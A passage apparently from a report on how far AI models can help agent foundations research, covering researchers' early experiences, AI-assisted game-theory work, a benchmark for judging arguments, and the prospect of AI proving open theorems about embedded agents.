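AI systems can now prove major theorems that had been open for decades, so researchers might use them to do some of the missing work. The first reports from agent foundations were discouraging. When somebody asked in March 2026 *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, the main answer came from John Wentworth, who works on theories of abstraction with David Lorell. They found language models useful as something like a better search engine, and occasionally for finishing a technically dense proof by combining known facts. For anything new, the models were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

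Later in the same discussion, someone asked whether Fable and Sol had changed this. The reply was that these models were clearly better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, and that the "jury's still out" on new theory.

By October 2026, some theoretical work in the field did depend on AI. The mathematics in *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Ngo supervised, was developed "with substantial AI assistance". The post studies players who settle into bad equilibria with their own future or counterfactual selves. An agent that presses red because it expects to press red later has a similar problem.

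Models are still weaker at judging arguments that nobody can check by proof or experiment. Cooper and colleagues collected 1,461 arguments against positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. Experts rated each argument's quality, and the test measures how closely a model's ratings match theirs. This test makes up 60 per cent of an index that also includes DTBench and a test of whether a model's opinions are consistent. In August 2026, the best model scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated maximum of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to approach the limit on judging arguments in about a year.

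Even a model that is only good at search could reduce the separation between fields, since a logician can use it to find that an economist solved a similar problem in 1993. It could also supply the rare combinations of tools that Steinhardt thought most progress needs.

Proving theorems is likely to be the next part of this research that AI changes. Some open questions about embedded agents are ordinary mathematical problems, such as whether the rescaled version of joint AIXI can learn environments that involve chance. An AI could settle such a question, and a computer could check the proof. If the theories have stayed separate because the proofs are difficult, they should start to converge within a few years. If researchers lack the right definitions, or if Wyeth is right that no single theory exists, AI will add many theorems to each theory without unifying them.
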